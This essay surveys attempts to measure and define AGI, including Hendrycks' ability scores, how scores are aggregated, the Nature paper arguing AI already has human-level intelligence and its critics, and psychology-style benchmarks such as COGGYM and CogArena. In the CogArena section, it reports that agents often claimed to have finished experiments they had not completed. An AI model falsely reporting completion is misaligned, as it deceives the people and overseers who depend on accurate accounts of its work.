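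Google DeepMind followed the levels with a cognitive framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which criticises existing efforts for missing parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. The framework identifies ten faculties, including perception, memory and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that a system could have all ten without ever using them on its own initiative.

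Dan Hendrycks and colleagues went further and published scores in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results, and made each worth 10% of the total.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
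|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for storing new memories, so an interrogator who asked either one what it had learned last week would have been asking about memories it didn't have.

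Researchers still use these scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its figures for a leading model from Hendrycks and colleagues, although the newest model in their table is GPT-5. The ten abilities leave out six physical or sensory ones, as the paper also explains, so a machine could score 100% without being able to tie a shoelace.

### Averages and weak points

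Suppose two invented systems take tests of five abilities, each marked out of 100.

| | Knowledge | Maths | Reasoning | Vision | Lasting memory | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 80 | 5 |
| System B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Only A has reached the human level if that means averaging at least 75, and only B has if it means scoring at least 60 on every ability. Requiring 75 on most abilities, which is closer to DeepMind's approach, again favours A.

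An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which is sometimes unreasonable. A doctor who forgets every patient overnight can't make up for it by knowing more anatomy. Requiring a minimum score on every ability avoids this, but the requirement gets harder to meet as the list of abilities grows. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only about a 35% chance of passing all ten. Someone with severe amnesia might also fail the requirement by scoring close to zero for lasting memory, but we would not conclude that they lack general intelligence.

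*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) favours rewarding balance across abilities. One simple way is to use the geometric mean, which for five scores is the fifth root of their product. System A then gets 54 and System B gets 70. GPT-5's average across Hendrycks's ten abilities is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero. A headline such as "57% of the way to AGI" therefore depends on how the scores are combined as well as on the model.

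### The case that machines are already there

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They assume that people have it. A pocket calculator does not have it, even though it is better at arithmetic than anyone. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one.

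We conclude that other people are intelligent because this best explains how they talk, act and solve problems. We don't look inside their heads to check that they understand. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, where all four academics work, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, where they can cite results such as GPT-4.5's win in the imitation game. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February they thought the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that nobody should demand the third, because hardly any human would pass it.

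In September OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Machines have therefore arguably reached the third tier as well. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

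Chen and colleagues also reject the common requirements that a generally intelligent machine be perfect, master every subject or work the way a brain does. They argue that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, to different degrees. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* criticises sceptics who revise their hypotheses after each new success for "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

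Company leaders made similar claims with much less argument. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavily optimised prompts. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but asked how robust its abilities were. Unlike Huang and Brockman, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had named a standard, under which a machine would have to complete eight of ten very different tasks.

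### Four of the objections

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, most of them briefly. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, drew replies from philosophers and other readers, many of whom thought Chen and colleagues' answers were too quick.

One objection is that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan noted that they don't address the conflict with Searle's Chinese room, whose occupant could answer such questions without understanding them. Evidence from inside a model is harder to dismiss. Othello-GPT represented the board internally, and changing that representation changed its moves in the predicted way. But that result concerns a board game, and several leading video models still generate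 videos in which balls pass through holes half as wide as the balls.

Another view is that intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues consider this a bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story replied that their definition of general intelligence is based on what humans can do, so if controlling a body counts as a cognitive task, the alien may be intelligent but lack general intelligence in their sense. Will Conner added that the usual reason for requiring a body is the need to adapt to feedback from the world, and that Hawking did adapt to such feedback.

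Story's reply exposes only a small inconsistency, because the definition covers "almost all" tasks. Conner's point is more important, but a system can get feedback without a body, as a model does after every move in ARC-AGI-3.

The article also denies that intelligence requires agency. Language models generally act only when given a task, just as the Oracle of Delphi answered only when consulted. Conner thought this argument was far too brief. He thought a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt its behaviour to pursue them. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this, because players have to work out what counts as winning. GPT-6 Astra's success there, seven months after the *Nature* article, weakens Conner's further suggestion that language models could never be generally intelligent, but it does not show that they would look for something to do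 without being given a task.

Finally, language models are slow learners. A child picks up a word from a few examples, whereas a model needs vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. But anyone who shares Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning will say that the second player is more intelligent. The example assumes that intelligence is a matter of skill, which is the point in dispute. Elisa Freschi argued that such a large difference in data suggests a different process, with the baby recognising a pattern and the model relying on quantity. She may be right, but Chen and colleagues never claimed that the process was the same.

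### How much we know about each kind of mind

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, accepted that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but argued that the inference must take account of everything we know. A glance is normally enough to tell you that a piece of fruit in a grocery shop grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent years making convincing fake fruit. Similarly, we know that a person answers with an ordinary human brain, while a team of engineers built a language model to produce good answers. Maudlin concluded that the same behaviour can justify calling the person intelligent but not the machine.

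He is right that background knowledge matters. But you can cut the fruit open or taste it, and the more checks it passes, the less it matters that fakes exist. New puzzles and unexpected changes to old ones check a machine in the same way. When another reader asked whether any performance could be good enough, Maudlin said no, citing a giant lookup table like Block's. But nobody could build such a table, so behaviour can still be strong evidence.

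In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as equally mysterious. He argues that we don't fully understand how human minds work, and have no explanation other than intelligence for what they do. But people designed language models, and we know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of text. Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

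No machine could meet that standard, because a machine's mechanism fully explains its behaviour. If neuroscience were ever complete, people might not meet it either, and it would be odd to conclude that they had stopped being intelligent. Vannacci also conflates knowing how developers train a model with knowing how the model works. Researchers knew that Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next move, but they had to probe its activations to learn that it represented the board. Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, admits that nobody has a detailed account of how language models acquired their abilities.

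Even so, machines are easier to inspect than people. Researchers can record every activation in a model they have access to, change any of them and run the same question again, which they can't do with a person. Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines from the outside because we judge people that way. But we judge people that way partly because we have little choice. If a model's internals can help show whether it worked out an answer or recalled it, treating machines and people alike is a weak reason to ignore them.

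Some critics reject the question itself. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the article for treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing, but its deeper objection is to asking whether current AI has either. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American in 2024 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities, and some of these interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. If Gopnik is right, though, adding up scores for ten abilities produces a number that doesn't measure anything in particular.

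### Testing an unfamiliar mind

An inference to the best explanation is weak unless that explanation has been compared with strong alternatives and found better. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell proposes testing machines with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. Testers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in other minds, look for other explanations of a success, vary the questions, ask how the subject reached its answers, separate competence from performance, and study its mistakes.

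She illustrates the search for other explanations with an experiment in which infants chose between a helpful puppet and an unhelpful one. In 2007, nearly all of them reached for the helper, and the researchers took this as a preference for kindness. In 2012, another team noticed that the climber bounced after reaching the top of the hill but not when the other puppet pushed it down. When they changed where the bouncing happened, the infants' choices followed it. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new version might have made it harder to see what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

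That took 17 years. AI companies replace their models every few months, so testers rarely have time to correct one another like this before everyone moves on to the next model.

Mitchell and Martha Lewis used letter puzzles to test the effect of varying the questions. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", how should "pqrs" change? GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on such puzzles. When Mitchell and Lewis rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models they tested did substantially worse.

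To learn how models reach their answers, Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other reasoning models a simpler version of ARC and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the models got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules relied on the numbers used to encode colours, though those numbers were supposed to be irrelevant. Accuracy alone would have overstated how well the models grasped the ideas behind the puzzles.

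The models' stated rules were self-reports, so they need checking too. They almost always matched the grids the models produced, which Mitchell takes as evidence that the rules were faithful. But a rule made up afterwards to fit the grid would also match. With images instead of numbers, the models sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid because they had misjudged something simple, such as its size. In those cases, the score understated their competence.

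### Right answers and human answers

Chen and colleagues say that a machine need not think like a person, so their case depends on whether it can do the tasks. Two projects from autumn 2026 help to separate that question from whether the machine resembles us.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, gave 50 language models 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame each person deserves when several contributed to an accident. The researchers therefore measured how closely a model's average answers followed people's average answers, using R², the square of the correlation. R² is 1 when the two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly. They also split the human participants into random halves and compared their answers to measure how well people agree with one another.

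| Type of experiment | Best model compared with people | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and newer models came closer to people, but much more slowly than their scores in mathematics, science and programming rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that current training works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check a judgement about blame.

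Poor experiments are unlikely to explain the gap. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recognising an experiment also did not seem to help Gemini. It could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but its answers did not match people's significantly better when it recalled the paper better.

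The models might also differ from people because they perform better. Wu and colleagues doubt this, but only 11 experiments came with accuracy figures, too few to settle the matter for the other 247. On those 11, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini matched people least on physical reasoning, where questions often have a right answer, so mistakes probably account for some of the gap there. The study included no model released after April 2026.

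In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents take part in ten experiments through a web browser, as people do. They scored whether an agent finished, how accurate it was, and whether its data showed the patterns that people reliably produce. Four inexpensive models each ran every experiment ten times, for a total of 400 sessions. Only 167 sessions passed every completion check, and in 191 of the others the agent said it had finished when it hadn't. A program that pressed random keys finished every time, so finishing is not a sign of intelligence.

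Fernandez and colleagues divide the human patterns into *capacities* and *biases*. A capacity is a pattern that an ideal player would also show. In a foraging game, for instance, an ideal player stays longer in one patch when the next is harder to reach. A bias is a departure from ideal play, or a preference that no theory requires. An agent that lacks a capacity is doing badly, but an agent may lack a bias and still do as well as a person or better.

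The agents reproduced biases in 66% of testable cases and capacities in only 31%. A single human-likeness score would have hidden this difference, and the biases would have made the agents look more able than they were. The imitation game has the same problem, since a machine can win it by style.

These numbers are weak evidence about the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did each experiment once, scored 0.66 for human patterns, compared with an average of 0.49 for the cheaper models in sessions with enough data. The browser software also put the agents at a disadvantage by showing them still screenshots even when the task was to judge movement. No people have taken these exact versions of the experiments, so the accuracy scores rely on data from the original studies.

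The agents' results still differed sharply between some experiments. They preferred to save more lives in every session of the moral dilemmas that could be tested, but in the memory experiment they never recognised pictures they had already seen at a rate reliably above chance.
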